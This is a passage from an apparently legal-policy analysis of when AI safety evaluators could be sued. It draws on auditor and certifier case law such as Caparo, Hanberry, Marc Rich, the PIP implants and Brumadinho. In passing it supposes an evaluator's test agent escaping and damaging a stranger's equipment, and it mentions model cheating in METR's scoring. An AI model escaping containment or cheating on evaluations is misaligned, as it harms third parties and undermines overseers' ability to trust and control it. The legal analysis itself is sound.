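English law reached a similar place by asking what an audit is for. Caparo Industries started buying shares in Fidelity plc a few days before Fidelity published its 1984 accounts. It said that it bought more because of the accounts, and it eventually took the company over. Caparo then sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence. The House of Lords in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) decided the case on assumed facts, so the judges never had to say whether the audit was careless. They confined liability for a careless statement that causes financial loss to cases where:

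- the defendant gave the statement or advice to a known recipient;
- the defendant knew the specific purpose for which the recipient wanted it;
- the recipient relied on it for that purpose and lost money.

Caparo's claim failed even though it already owned shares when it bought more. Parliament had required audits so that shareholders could use their rights together at the company's general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

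When a law requires AI audits, as Illinois's does, a court that reasoned like the House of Lords would ask whether the legislature meant those audits to guide the public, the state or the developer's customers. Lawmakers who want a hospital to be able to sue over a careless audit should say so in the act.

Auditors can still face claims from third parties despite *Caparo*. Huntley and Mirchandani (1996), in *Liability of auditors*, cite the 1995 High Court decision in *ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn* as evidence.

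### Applying the tests to a system card

All of these cases concern accountants, so applying them to AI is a prediction. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an evaluator in METR's position had been careless, and a fund manager read the report, bought shares in a company that depends on the model, and lost money.

The fund manager would almost certainly have no negligence claim. The evaluator didn't know about the purchase, had no dealings with the fund and wrote for the general public. Its warnings would also count against the claim. METR told readers that none of its time-horizon figures was a robust measurement, and a reader who ignored such a warning would struggle to show that relying on the figures was justifiable.

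Privately supplied reports are different. The table below covers cases in which the report was careless and the reader justifiably relied on it and lost money.

| What the evaluator knew | New York | Section 552, as in California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report would go online for anyone to read | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| The developer would show it to a few hospital groups deciding whether to buy access, but did not name them | Probably no claim | Probably a claim | Uncertain |
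| One named hospital group would use it to decide on a purchase, and the evaluator met its managers to discuss it | Probably a claim | Probably a claim | Probably a claim |

An evaluator therefore risks more liability by addressing a careless report to one hospital than by publishing it online for everyone. This is an odd result if the aim is to make public safety assessments reliable, but it follows from Cardozo's worry about liability to an indeterminate class, since anyone can read a free document on the internet.

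Some of the reasons for protecting accountants apply less well to AI evaluators. Lucas stressed that an auditor only checks accounts that the company has written. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was similar, but for its Sol estimate METR took the measurement itself, using its own tasks, which made it closer to the bean weighers. However, Lucas also distinguished an audit from a weight that anyone can check, because an audit requires judgement at every stage. METR's estimate for Sol also required a lot of judgement, because it depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

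Lucas also thought that lenders and investors could protect themselves, for example by paying for their own audit or demanding better terms. A large hospital group can commission its own test of an AI model, but it needs the developer's agreement to examine a version without safeguards. A small clinic can't realistically do either. Buyers of AI systems therefore depend more on the published assessment than Osborne's investors did, since those investors were mostly experienced and included one of the company's directors.

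His third concern was that auditors would respond to wide liability by raising prices or avoiding young companies, and that audits would improve little. He noted that nobody had shown the court data to support New Jersey's more hopeful prediction, though his own also rested mostly on economic reasoning.

Section 552 looks like a workable compromise for AI. It lets an evaluator decide whom to advise and set its price and insurance accordingly. A hospital that wants protection can ask the developer to have the report addressed to the hospital. But Section 552 does nothing for people who rely on the public version of the report.

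### What fraud changes

Ultramares lost on negligence but won a new trial on fraud. To succeed in a fraud claim, an outsider generally has to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement;
- the defendant knew that it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true;
- the defendant intended or expected people like the claimant to act on it;
- the claimant relied on it and lost money.

The fund manager who could not sue over a careless online report might therefore be able to sue over a dishonest one. Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability is not a reason to bar that claim, because an evaluator can avoid the risk by not lying.

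Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's accounts. It had also certified that, in its opinion, the balance sheet gave a true view of the company's finances. In Cardozo's account, someone who certifies a fact they claim to know can be liable if it is false, even if they believed it. He called this the "pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". An expert's opinion can also be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the expert can't really have believed it.

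AI evaluations also mix statements of fact, such as "the model failed all 200 attempts", with opinions, such as "the model does not pose a serious cyber risk". An evaluator that never opens its logs, and so certifies crashed test runs as failed attacks, is grossly negligent. Under Cardozo's reasoning, a jury could also infer fraud, because the evaluator claimed to know something it had never checked. The evaluator would have to answer for this even if only junior staff were at fault. Cardozo held Touche responsible for how its subordinates did the work, though he left the question of fraud to a new trial.

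Proving fraud is still much harder than proving carelessness. The Osborne jury rejected the fraud claim even though a senior auditor had found $1.3 million of missing liabilities a month before the firm approved the accounts. Claimants usually need internal messages or a witness from inside the evaluator, and they rarely have either before they sue.

### When a prospectus cites the evaluator

US securities law gives investors a stronger claim in one situation. A company that offers shares to the public files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which Lucas quotes, lets a buyer of the shares sue an outside expert if:

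- the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact needed to make it accurate;
- the untrue or misleading part was one that the document attributed to the expert, or was in the expert's report or valuation;
- the expert was an accountant, engineer or appraiser, or had a profession that "gives authority to a statement made by him";
- the expert had consented to being named as the person who prepared or certified that material.

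The expert has to prove that it investigated reasonably, had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, and did believe it, so the buyer doesn't have to prove carelessness. A buyer who already knew that the statement was false can't recover.

The act limits this liability. Only people who bought the shares can claim, and only for their out-of-pocket loss. If an investor paid $50 for a share now worth $30, the claim is for at most $20, whatever profit the investor had hoped for. The total can't exceed the size of the offering. An expert can therefore estimate its maximum liability before it consents, which Touche could not do in 1924.

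Suppose an AI developer's prospectus quotes an outside evaluator's conclusion that its model is safe to deploy, with the evaluator's consent. The evaluator might argue that AI evaluation is not a profession that gives authority to a statement, but the act mentions engineers, and a company would be unlikely to cite the evaluator unless its name carried weight with investors. If the court let the claim proceed, the evaluator would have to prove that its investigation was reasonable without any agreed standard to point to.

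A system card on a company's website doesn't create this liability by itself, and an evaluator can refuse to be named in a prospectus. The act also protects only people who buy the developer's shares, so a hospital that buys access to the model can't claim under it. The Accounting Today article proposes closing this gap with an "AI prospectus", a standard document describing a system's abilities, known failures and independently verified claims, with liability for misrepresentation. No such disclosure was compulsory when the article appeared.

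### Who could recover money in the invented case

The evaluator in the invented case ran three tests and reported that the model had passed eight. The evaluator has $1 million in assets and $5 million of insurance.

The developer could easily show that the evaluator broke the contract, but the cap limits that claim to the $400,000 fee. A fraud claim might avoid the cap, but the developer's head of safety testing knew the report was false, so the developer would find it hard to argue that anyone had deceived it.

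Suppose the developer, with the evaluator's knowledge, showed the report to a hospital group, and the group paid $3 million for access it can no longer use. Suppose also that a fund manager found the report online and lost $10 million on the developer's shares. Both could sue the evaluator for fraud if they can prove that they relied on the report and it caused their losses. The fund manager could sue under section 11 only if the shares came from a public offering whose documents cited the report with the evaluator's consent.

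Collecting the money is harder, because the evaluator's insurance covers carelessness and the insurer may well refuse to pay for a lie. If it refused and nobody else claimed, the hospitals and the fund manager would share the evaluator's $1 million in proportion to their losses, and the hospitals would get about $230,000.

Suppose instead that the five missing tests had crashed, that the evaluator carelessly but honestly believed they had run, and that a court found no fraud. The fund manager would get nothing. The hospitals could sue for negligent misrepresentation, because the evaluator knew the report was for them. The insurance would cover their whole $3 million, leaving them far better off than if the evaluator had been dishonest.

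## When a wrong safety assessment leads to injury or damage

Courts let people sue a party they never dealt with much more readily for injury or damaged property than for lost money. A fund manager who never read an evaluator's report can't claim to have lost money by trusting it, but someone who falls ill from a pathogen that the evaluated model helped to make may be able to sue the evaluator without having read the report.

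Cardozo, who protected Touche from Ultramares, had also helped establish this difference. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), recounts his 1916 opinion in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* A wooden wheel on the plaintiff's car collapsed and injured him. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, but Cardozo held the company liable because a badly made car obviously endangers whoever drives it.

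Liability for physical harm is usually easier to predict than liability for financial loss, because a defective wheel can injure only the people in or near the car, while a false balance sheet can mislead many lenders. AI may be an exception, since an epidemic caused with its help could injure millions of people. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

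### Negligent undertaking and false information

Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts deals with negligent undertaking. This means carelessly performing a service that protects other people. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* sets out the version that California uses. The injured person has to prove that:

- the defendant undertook, for payment or for free, to provide a service to somebody else;
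- the defendant should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third persons;
- the defendant did not take reasonable care in performing it;
- this carelessness led to physical harm to a third person;
- the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or the defendant had taken on a duty that its client owed to the third person, or the harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the defendant.

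The last element can be met in any one of three ways. Suppose a landlord hires an engineer to inspect a lift. If the engineer carelessly tells the landlord to remove a working brake, that increases the risk. If the landlord hands over the whole job of keeping the lift safe, the engineer has taken on the landlord's duty to the tenants. If the landlord cancels another inspection because the engineer passed the lift, the landlord has relied on the engineer. A tenant who is hurt when the lift falls can meet this element without having heard of the engineer.

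Section 311 covers careless false information. Under this section, a person can claim if:

- the defendant carelessly gave somebody false information;
- the recipient reasonably relied on it and did something because of it;
- this action caused physical harm to the recipient, or to a third person whom the defendant should have expected it to endanger.

The defendant can be careless in how it checked the information or in how it communicated it. Somebody must have relied on the information, but not necessarily the victim. If the landlord reopens the lift because the engineer called it safe, an injured tenant could also sue under section 311.

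Neither section covers a person who has suffered no physical harm. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a claim over an allegedly false certificate that chickens were humanely raised. Section 311 did not apply because the buyer was not injured.

### The exploding extinguisher and the slippery shoes

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit testing company, had tested the manufacturer's extinguishers against its own standards and put them on a public list of approved products. The extinguisher had a label with the testing company's name and the word "Inspected".

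Underwriters' had not made or sold the extinguisher, and it had no contract with Hempstead or his employer. It asked the Delaware court to reject his claim without a trial. To decide that request, the court assumed that Underwriters' had been careless in approving the design.

The judge found no earlier decision about a testing company, but thought a Virginia court would probably apply section 324A. The county's fire code let the official who chose extinguishers for apartment buildings rely on the list, so the listing had helped the manufacturer make the sale. Underwriters' said it didn't approve designs at all, which the judge called "straining at words". He thought that if Underwriters' had been careless, it had obviously exposed Hempstead to more risk than if it had taken reasonable care. He let the case go to trial without finding that Underwriters' had been careless.

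His comparison favors victims, because a careless test nearly always leaves more danger than a careful one. A stricter court could ask whether the careless test left people in more danger than no test at all. Hempstead might have met even that standard, since the listing helped to put the extinguisher in the building. Someone harmed by an AI model would find the standard harder to meet if the developer was free to release the model without any evaluator's approval.

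Two years later, another court considered a seal of approval that the victim herself had trusted. Mrs Hanberry bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine and slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day. The magazine's publisher, Hearst, said it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". She alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

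In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman slipped and was injured in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. The California Court of Appeal held that she could sue Hearst, the magazine's publisher, for negligent misrepresentation, citing section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for money, so it owed ordinary care to the people it encouraged to buy them. Hearst argued that calling the products "good ones" was only an opinion, and that the seal promised nothing more than a replacement or refund. The court rejected both arguments because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert, and a promise of a refund did not limit its liability for her injuries.

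But the judges refused to make Hearst liable without fault. Hearst had at most claimed to test samples, so it should not have to pay for an injury caused by a single badly made pair. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator that carefully tests one version of a model should not answer for changes the developer makes afterwards.

*Hanberry* has had limited influence. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described it as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and rejected a claim against a magazine that had merely carried the advertisement. An evaluator is in a position like Hearst's if it sells a developer the right to print "independently tested" on sales material, but not if the developer simply mentions it in a system card. METR also takes no fee, which would help it against a claim modelled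 on *Hanberry* but not against one under section 324A, which also covers free services.

### The sinking of the *Nicholas H*

English judges have been less sympathetic to people who sue inspectors. In February 1986, a crack appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, a ship carrying lead and zinc concentrate from South America. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a nonprofit classification society that sets and checks standards for ships, recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected because this would have meant unloading the cargo. The surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary repairs. The welding cracked within about a day, and the ship sank a week after leaving port, with no deaths.

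The cargo was worth more than $6 million. International rules limited the shipowners' liability according to the size of the ship, and the shipowners settled for about $500,000. The cargo owners sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness had sunk the ship, but held by four votes to one that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

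Lord Steyn, who gave the majority's reasons, asked whether a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". He thought it would upset the division of risk between shipowners and cargo owners, on which both had based their insurance. NKK would pass its costs on to shipowners, who would lose some of the benefit of their limited liability. He also pointed out that NKK worked for the safety of lives and ships at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Faced with lawsuits, classification societies might become defensive or refuse to inspect the ships that most needed inspection.

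Lord Lloyd dissented. The surveyor knew the cargo was on board and would be lost if the ship sank, and the owners were almost bound to follow his advice. Lord Lloyd thought that when carelessness causes physical damage to people or property this closely connected to it, only an exceptional case could justify refusing to recognise a duty of care. He called the supposed effect on insurance costs guesswork because the court had heard no evidence of it.

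Lord Steyn's argument about shipping contracts is hard to apply to AI, because someone who dies in an attack hasn't agreed on a division of risk with the developer, and no shipping convention limits the developer's liability. His concern that liability would make inspectors defensive applies much better, since METR and the UK institute also work for the public and can decline an evaluation. But the case was about metal ore, which the cargo owners could insure, and the Lords didn't have to decide how they would have ruled if the crew had drowned.

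Lord Steyn also distinguished NKK's advice from harm that a surveyor causes directly, for example by dropping a lit cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo. An evaluator whose test agent escapes and damages a stranger's equipment would be closer to that surveyor, and would find it harder to deny that it owed a duty of care.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The largest test of a certifier's liability involved a French manufacturer of breast implants, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell its implants in the European Union, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that checks medical devices under EU law. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German group, which examined the design file and periodically audited PIP's quality system, including sterilisation, purchasing and complaints. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 inspections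 between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the regulations.

The design file specified a medical silicone gel, but PIP filled some of the implants with an industrial gel and hid the drums and the orders for it during TÜV's audits. When the fraud was discovered in 2010, about 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 of them later had theirs removed.

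PIP left clues, however. According to a 2023 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*), TÜV's auditors checked raw materials by reading purchase orders. From 2002, PIP's orders for the approved gel were too small for the number of implants it was making, and in 2004 it ordered none. The auditors had also found serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling.

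TÜV argued that its job was to check samples of documents. To notice the shortage, it would have had to separate one gel from the seven others that PIP bought from the same supplier, and then compare the amount bought with production and stocks. It said an auditor had no reason to do this without a specific sign that something was wrong with the gel.

The EU Court of Justice addressed the underlying question in a case called *Schmitt* (C-219/15) in February 2017. The Cour de cassation summarises its answer in two parts:

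- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The purpose of its work is to protect the people who end up with the devices. Whether a careless notified body has to compensate them depends on national law, as long as that law doesn't treat claims based on EU rules worse than similar domestic claims or make them practically impossible to win.

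The second part allows a certifier to be held liable in one member state but not in another for the same inspections. Courts had disagreed even within France. In November 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable, and TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The newspaper also reported that a Paris court found no proof of fault by TÜV in another woman's case. In July 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the Toulon judgment.

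The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris. In May 2021, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the Paris judges held TÜV responsible, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010. They thought that by the start of that period the evidence justified a surprise visit, which would have left PIP no time to hide the drums.

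The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of liability in May 2023. It also quashed the limited award to a distributor, J&D Medicals, because it found the starting date inconsistent with evidence that the auditors could have seen the missing gel purchases years earlier. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further rulings, in January and June 2024, in which the same court accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect.

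These women had an advantage over the cargo owners in London because French law lets someone outside a contract sue over a breach that harmed them, without establishing a special duty of care. The court also approved provisional payments to each woman of €3,000 for anxiety and €3,000 for the infringement of her right to have her health respected. A woman whose implant never ruptured could therefore receive money, whereas section 324A would require physical harm.

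The claimants still had to prove which implants they had. In a separate case in February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) allowed claims by 13,456 women but rejected claims by 6,205 whose documents did not show they had received the model TÜV had certified.

The duty in *Schmitt* is reasonable for AI evaluators. An evaluator can't investigate everything, but if it sees a model's refusal rate jump overnight without explanation, it has a reason to ask for the logs. PIP's fraud did not excuse TÜV, because TÜV had the evidence to suspect something was wrong.

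### A wrongly cleared model in an attack

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with its safeguards on and carelessly reports that it can't break into hospital networks. A criminal later uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. A patient dies because a ventilator stops, and the hospital loses $5 million in cancelled operations. The patient's death is physical harm, so the family can try to rely on sections 324A and 311. The hospital's loss is financial, so it would probably have to meet the stricter rules for financial losses. In a biological attack, most of the serious harm would be physical, so more victims could use these sections.

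The family can plausibly argue that the evaluation was necessary to protect third persons, since a test for dangerous abilities has little other purpose. A government evaluator might reply that it serves the public as a whole. In *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals took this view of a state agency that investigated reports of child abuse. The agency owed a duty to the public at large, and to a particular person only if it had taken on that duty through its actions or an agreement.

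The family would also need one of the three alternatives in section 324A:

| Alternative | Stronger for the family | Weaker for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Increased risk | The developer removed a safeguard because of the report | The developer would have released the same model anyway |
| Taking on the developer's duty | The developer left all its cyber testing to the evaluator | The evaluator only repeated part of the developer's own testing |
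| Reliance | The executive who approved the release trusted the result | Nobody who made the decision had read the report |

California courts may interpret the second alternative fairly broadly. In 2018, the California Court of Appeal considered whether a safety consultant hired by an employer owed a duty to the employer's workers. According to Severson & Werson's summary, the court held that the consultant can be liable even if it has not fully taken over the employer's responsibilities. An AI evaluator that handled only biological testing might therefore owe a duty to people injured in a biological attack.

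### Proving the chain from the report to the attack

Under section 315 of the Restatement, a person has no duty to stop someone else from hurting others unless a special relationship exists. A county relied on this rule to contest a claim over its inspections, but the Arizona Court of Appeals (1989) held that the lower court had been wrong to dismiss the complaint. If a criminal used an AI system to hurt someone, the system's evaluator could raise the same defence, but the victim would be complaining about the evaluator's own testing rather than its failure to restrain the criminal.

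Van der Merwe and colleagues write that American courts now tend to excuse a defendant for harm caused by a third party's misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable. This should help victims, because an evaluator that tests whether criminals could use a model to attack hospitals can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. Yet some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. The article discusses developers, and judges may be more protective of evaluators, who don't supply the model to anyone.

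Even a sympathetic court would require the victim to prove four things: that a competent evaluation would have found the model's dangerous ability, that the developer would have acted on the finding, that the attacker used this model, and that the attacker could not have done the same harm without it. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, which is below the more-likely-than-not standard that civil courts normally apply to causation.

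The women with PIP implants could identify the product more easily, because surgeons could look at the implants and read the serial numbers in hospital records. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Logs of the attacker's conversations would help a great deal, but the developer usually holds them, and a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately may leave none.

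This seems a bigger obstacle for victims than the attacker's guilt. It will be greatest when several models have similar abilities, since the attacker could have switched to another model if the developer had blocked this one.

### Can an evaluator say that it only wrote a report?

The evaluator's simplest defence is that it gave the developer information and promised nothing to anybody else. Section 324A does require a real undertaking. In a ruling published by the Kansas Courts, the judges required evidence that the defendant had taken on, or meant to take on, an obligation to help someone, and had not merely acted. A stated intention isn't enough either. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court found that parents had undertaken nothing when they said they would not allow alcohol at their son's party but did nothing to enforce this.

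An engineering firm called SSM had some success with a similar argument. Midpage's *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc*, a summary of the case, explains that SSM measured emissions from a beryllium plant in Pennsylvania in 1971 and 1982. It found them above the legal limits and told the plant's owners, but not the government or the neighbours. A woman who had lived nearby and developed lung disease sued, and the trial court gave judgment for SSM. As the summary describes it, though, the complaint was that SSM had told too few people, not that its measurements were wrong. By contrast, an evaluator that carelessly reports a dangerous model as safe has failed at the service it agreed to perform.

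TÜV's French affiliate also tried the defence. It carried out most of the audits under a contract with the German company, which alone could decide whether to renew PIP's certificate or make a surprise visit. The Cour de cassation still held it liable, because its auditors had signed reports that played down the problems and recommended keeping the certificate. An evaluator that recommends releasing an AI system should expect French courts to respond similarly, even if the developer makes the final decision.

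The defence is stronger as an argument about scope. METR vouched only that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. If somebody used Sol to attack a power station, METR could fairly say that it had never agreed to test for that. A general warning that an evaluation isn't "oversight" is weaker protection against a claim by a stranger who never saw the warning. It may still help to show what the evaluator agreed to do, and it may make a developer's reliance on the evaluation less reasonable.

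### Injured people in the invented case

Suppose that all $200 million of harm in the invented case is injuries and property damage from a cyberattack, and that no victim had seen the evaluator's false report.

In an American court that applies section 324A, the victims could argue that the evaluator undertook to test the model for their protection and failed to use reasonable care. They would also need to show that one of the five tests the evaluator never ran would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would have fixed the problem. The head of safety testing already knew the report was false, which makes it harder to say that the developer relied on it. But the victims have a good argument if the executive who approved the release didn't know about the danger and would have stopped the release if told. If the executive would have released the model anyway, the victims would probably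 lose against the evaluator.

An English court might refuse the claim for damaged property because of *Marc Rich*, but the outcome of the injury claim is harder to predict. A French court would focus on whether the evaluator was at fault and whether that fault caused the harm.

The $400,000 cap in the contract would not bind the victims, but they would still recover very little. If the insurer refused to pay because the evaluator had lied, the victims would share the evaluator's own $1 million, or half a cent for each dollar of harm. If the tests had crashed but the evaluator honestly believed they had run, insurance would bring the total to $6 million. The hospitals that bought access to the model would also claim their $3 million from that total. If everyone shared in proportion to their losses, the hospitals would receive about $89,000, though they would have recovered the full $3 million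 if nobody had been hurt.

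## The view that named individuals should sign and answer personally

On this view, a named person should sign each safety assessment or release decision and answer personally if it was dishonest or careless. The main argument is that if a lawsuit would already bankrupt an evaluator, a bigger one is no extra threat to it, but the people who work for the evaluator or the developer can lose their careers and savings, and can go to prison.

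### What a name adds

A company can treat a fine as a business cost and pass it on to its shareholders. In 2019, a dam owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. The country's securities regulator later fined Vale 86 million reais (about €14 million), according to a *Q&A* on the case by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supports the victims. The regulator also fined one of Vale's directors 27 million reais for breaching his duty of care. Vale could easily pay its fine, but very few individuals could pay 27 million reais unless somebody else paid it for them. Appeals against the fines were still pending in February 2026.

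A signature also gives investigators a place to start. If the unsigned GPT-5.6 system card turned out to be wrong, an outsider would have to work out from internal messages who had read the test results and who had the power to delay the launch. A signatory can't easily say they thought a colleague was dealing with the problem.

Finally, an employee who has to sign can refuse. Managers may ignore a worried email, but if the law requires a signature, they can't release the model without it.

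The danger is that the company gives the job of signing to someone who can't stop a release. A mid-level engineer may understand the tests but have no say over the launch date, while the executive who controls the launch may not understand the tests. It seems sensible to ask for two signatures. The engineer would certify which tests were run and their results, and the executive would certify the decision to release the model despite the remaining risks.

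Signatories will also protect themselves. Before signing, an executive might ask six subordinates to certify their own parts of the work, and then add so many qualifications that the certificate means very little. Some of this is useful because it makes people check their work. But if each person vouches only for their own part, nobody may notice that the team tested one version of the model and released another.

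Good candidates may turn the job down. If a head of safety expects a 1% chance each year of losing $3 million because of a signature, the expected loss is $30,000 a year, which a large developer can add to the salary, but no salary makes up for the risk of prison in the same way. The people most worried about making a mistake are probably the ones a developer should want, and they are also the most likely to refuse.

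### Executives, audit partners and bank managers

The best-known personal certificates in business come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the securities regulator to certify each annual and quarterly report. Among other things, each of them certifies that:

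- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact;
- they are responsible for controls that bring important information to them, and have evaluated how well these work;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud by managers.

Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the act's requirements. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, and the maximum sentence is higher if the officer certified the report willfully.

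A test based on knowledge makes it harder to convict an executive who never asks questions. Section 302 reduces this problem by making executives vouch for the controls as well as the numbers. Because they must certify that bad news reaches them, it is harder for them to avoid hearing it deliberately.

These certificates cover a company's periodic reports to investors, so a false claim in a system card does not by itself breach them. A similar certificate for AI could state that the developer tested the same version it is releasing, that every test listed in the report ran to completion, and that the signatory has told the board about every unresolved failure. Somebody can check each of these claims. A certificate that the model is "safe" would be much less useful, since two honest experts might disagree.

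In the UK, the individual who led a company's audit signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the US, the firm signs and discloses the lead partner's name in a separate public filing. Naming partners does not necessarily make them easier to sue, since under the UK's Companies Act 2006 the individual takes on no civil liability simply by signing. The partner mainly risks their reputation, but that risk depends on readers being able to find out which of the partner's earlier audits went wrong, and nobody keeps a comparable record for AI evaluators.

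The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which covers banks and other financial firms, bases accountability on the manager's job instead of a certificate. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the firm gives to the regulator. If the firm breaks a rule in an area that the statement covers, the regulator can discipline the manager, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

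This regime covers careless managers as well as dishonest ones. It also covers failures where nobody signed anything, such as a test that should have been run but wasn't. At an AI developer, statements of responsibilities might make one executive answerable for testing dangerous abilities and another for the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. These statements would be worth checking for gaps before anything went wrong.

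### The Brumadinho dam

The Brumadinho case shows what can happen when individuals have to answer for a safety certificate. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from Vale's iron-ore mine collapsed and killed 272 people, including two unborn children. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that Vale had to give Brazil's mining agency a declaration of stability twice a year to keep operating the dam. Four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group separate from TÜV Rheinland, declared the dam stable.

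The dam's safety margin was thin. Engineers measure this margin with a factor of safety, which is the strength holding a slope up divided by the load pushing it down, and a slope with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) gives the dam a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. The calculation depended on water pressure measurements that the summary calls unreliable.

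TÜV SÜD was apparently not the first firm Vale asked. Prosecutors, citing unnamed witnesses, said the inspection firm Tractebel had refused to certify the dam as safe, and that Vale then stopped using the firm for regular inspections. Vale reportedly attributed the change to differences over the criteria for judging safety. Neither company had commented when Insurance Journal (2019) reported this. The prosecutors alleged that Vale had replaced reluctant auditors more than once.

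If this account is right, Tractebel's refusal protected nobody, because Vale could find another firm to sign. A law that requires signatures on AI safety assessments should therefore also require developers to disclose refusals. Otherwise, a developer could try one evaluator after another until one signed, and the public would see only the last certificate.

Fox News (2019) quotes translated internal TÜV SÜD emails, including one from May 2018 that says of the liquefaction studies that "everything points that it won't pass". Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign the declaration or risk losing the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*. Police arrested Namba after the collapse and later released him.

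TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD* reports that TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. The company says its declarations were legitimate, the dam was stable when the company issued them, and an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse.

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people and both companies, Vale and TÜV SÜD. According to Agência Brasil (2020), the prosecutors alleged that the companies had colluded and had known that the dam was in a critical condition but had not told the authorities. Eleven of the people charged worked for Vale and five for TÜV SÜD, including a manager in Germany. The main charge against them is intentional homicide in a form called *dolo eventual*, which is a much more serious accusation than carelessness. It means,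 roughly, that a person foresaw that others might die and accepted the risk.

The case has moved slowly. It had to start again in the federal courts in 2023 because of a dispute over which court should hear it. Hearings began on 23 February 2026, with 76 sessions planned up to 17 May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). The judge may then send the case to a jury (Agência Brasil, 2026).

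Three of the TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale tried to end the case against them by citing a federal police report that blamed the collapse on drilling that injected water into the dam. The original charges had described liquefaction with no particular trigger. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice unanimously rejected their request on 16 June 2026. The lead judge, Sebastião Reis Júnior, said that long-standing failures and a final trigger could both have contributed, and that the trial should settle the technical dispute.

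People who sign AI safety assessments might raise a similar defence. Someone who wrongly certified a model's safeguards could blame an attack on a software update the developer installed later. If the safeguards had been weak from the start, the weakness and the update could both be causes.

German prosecutors have been even slower. They have been investigating in Munich since 2019 but had charged nobody by 1 December 2026, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. In May they said they expected to finish by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*.

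In a civil case in Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million from the company, TÜV SÜD. The German court is applying Brazilian law and heard from engineers in December 2026. According to Último Segundo, a ruling is expected in 2027 at the earliest.

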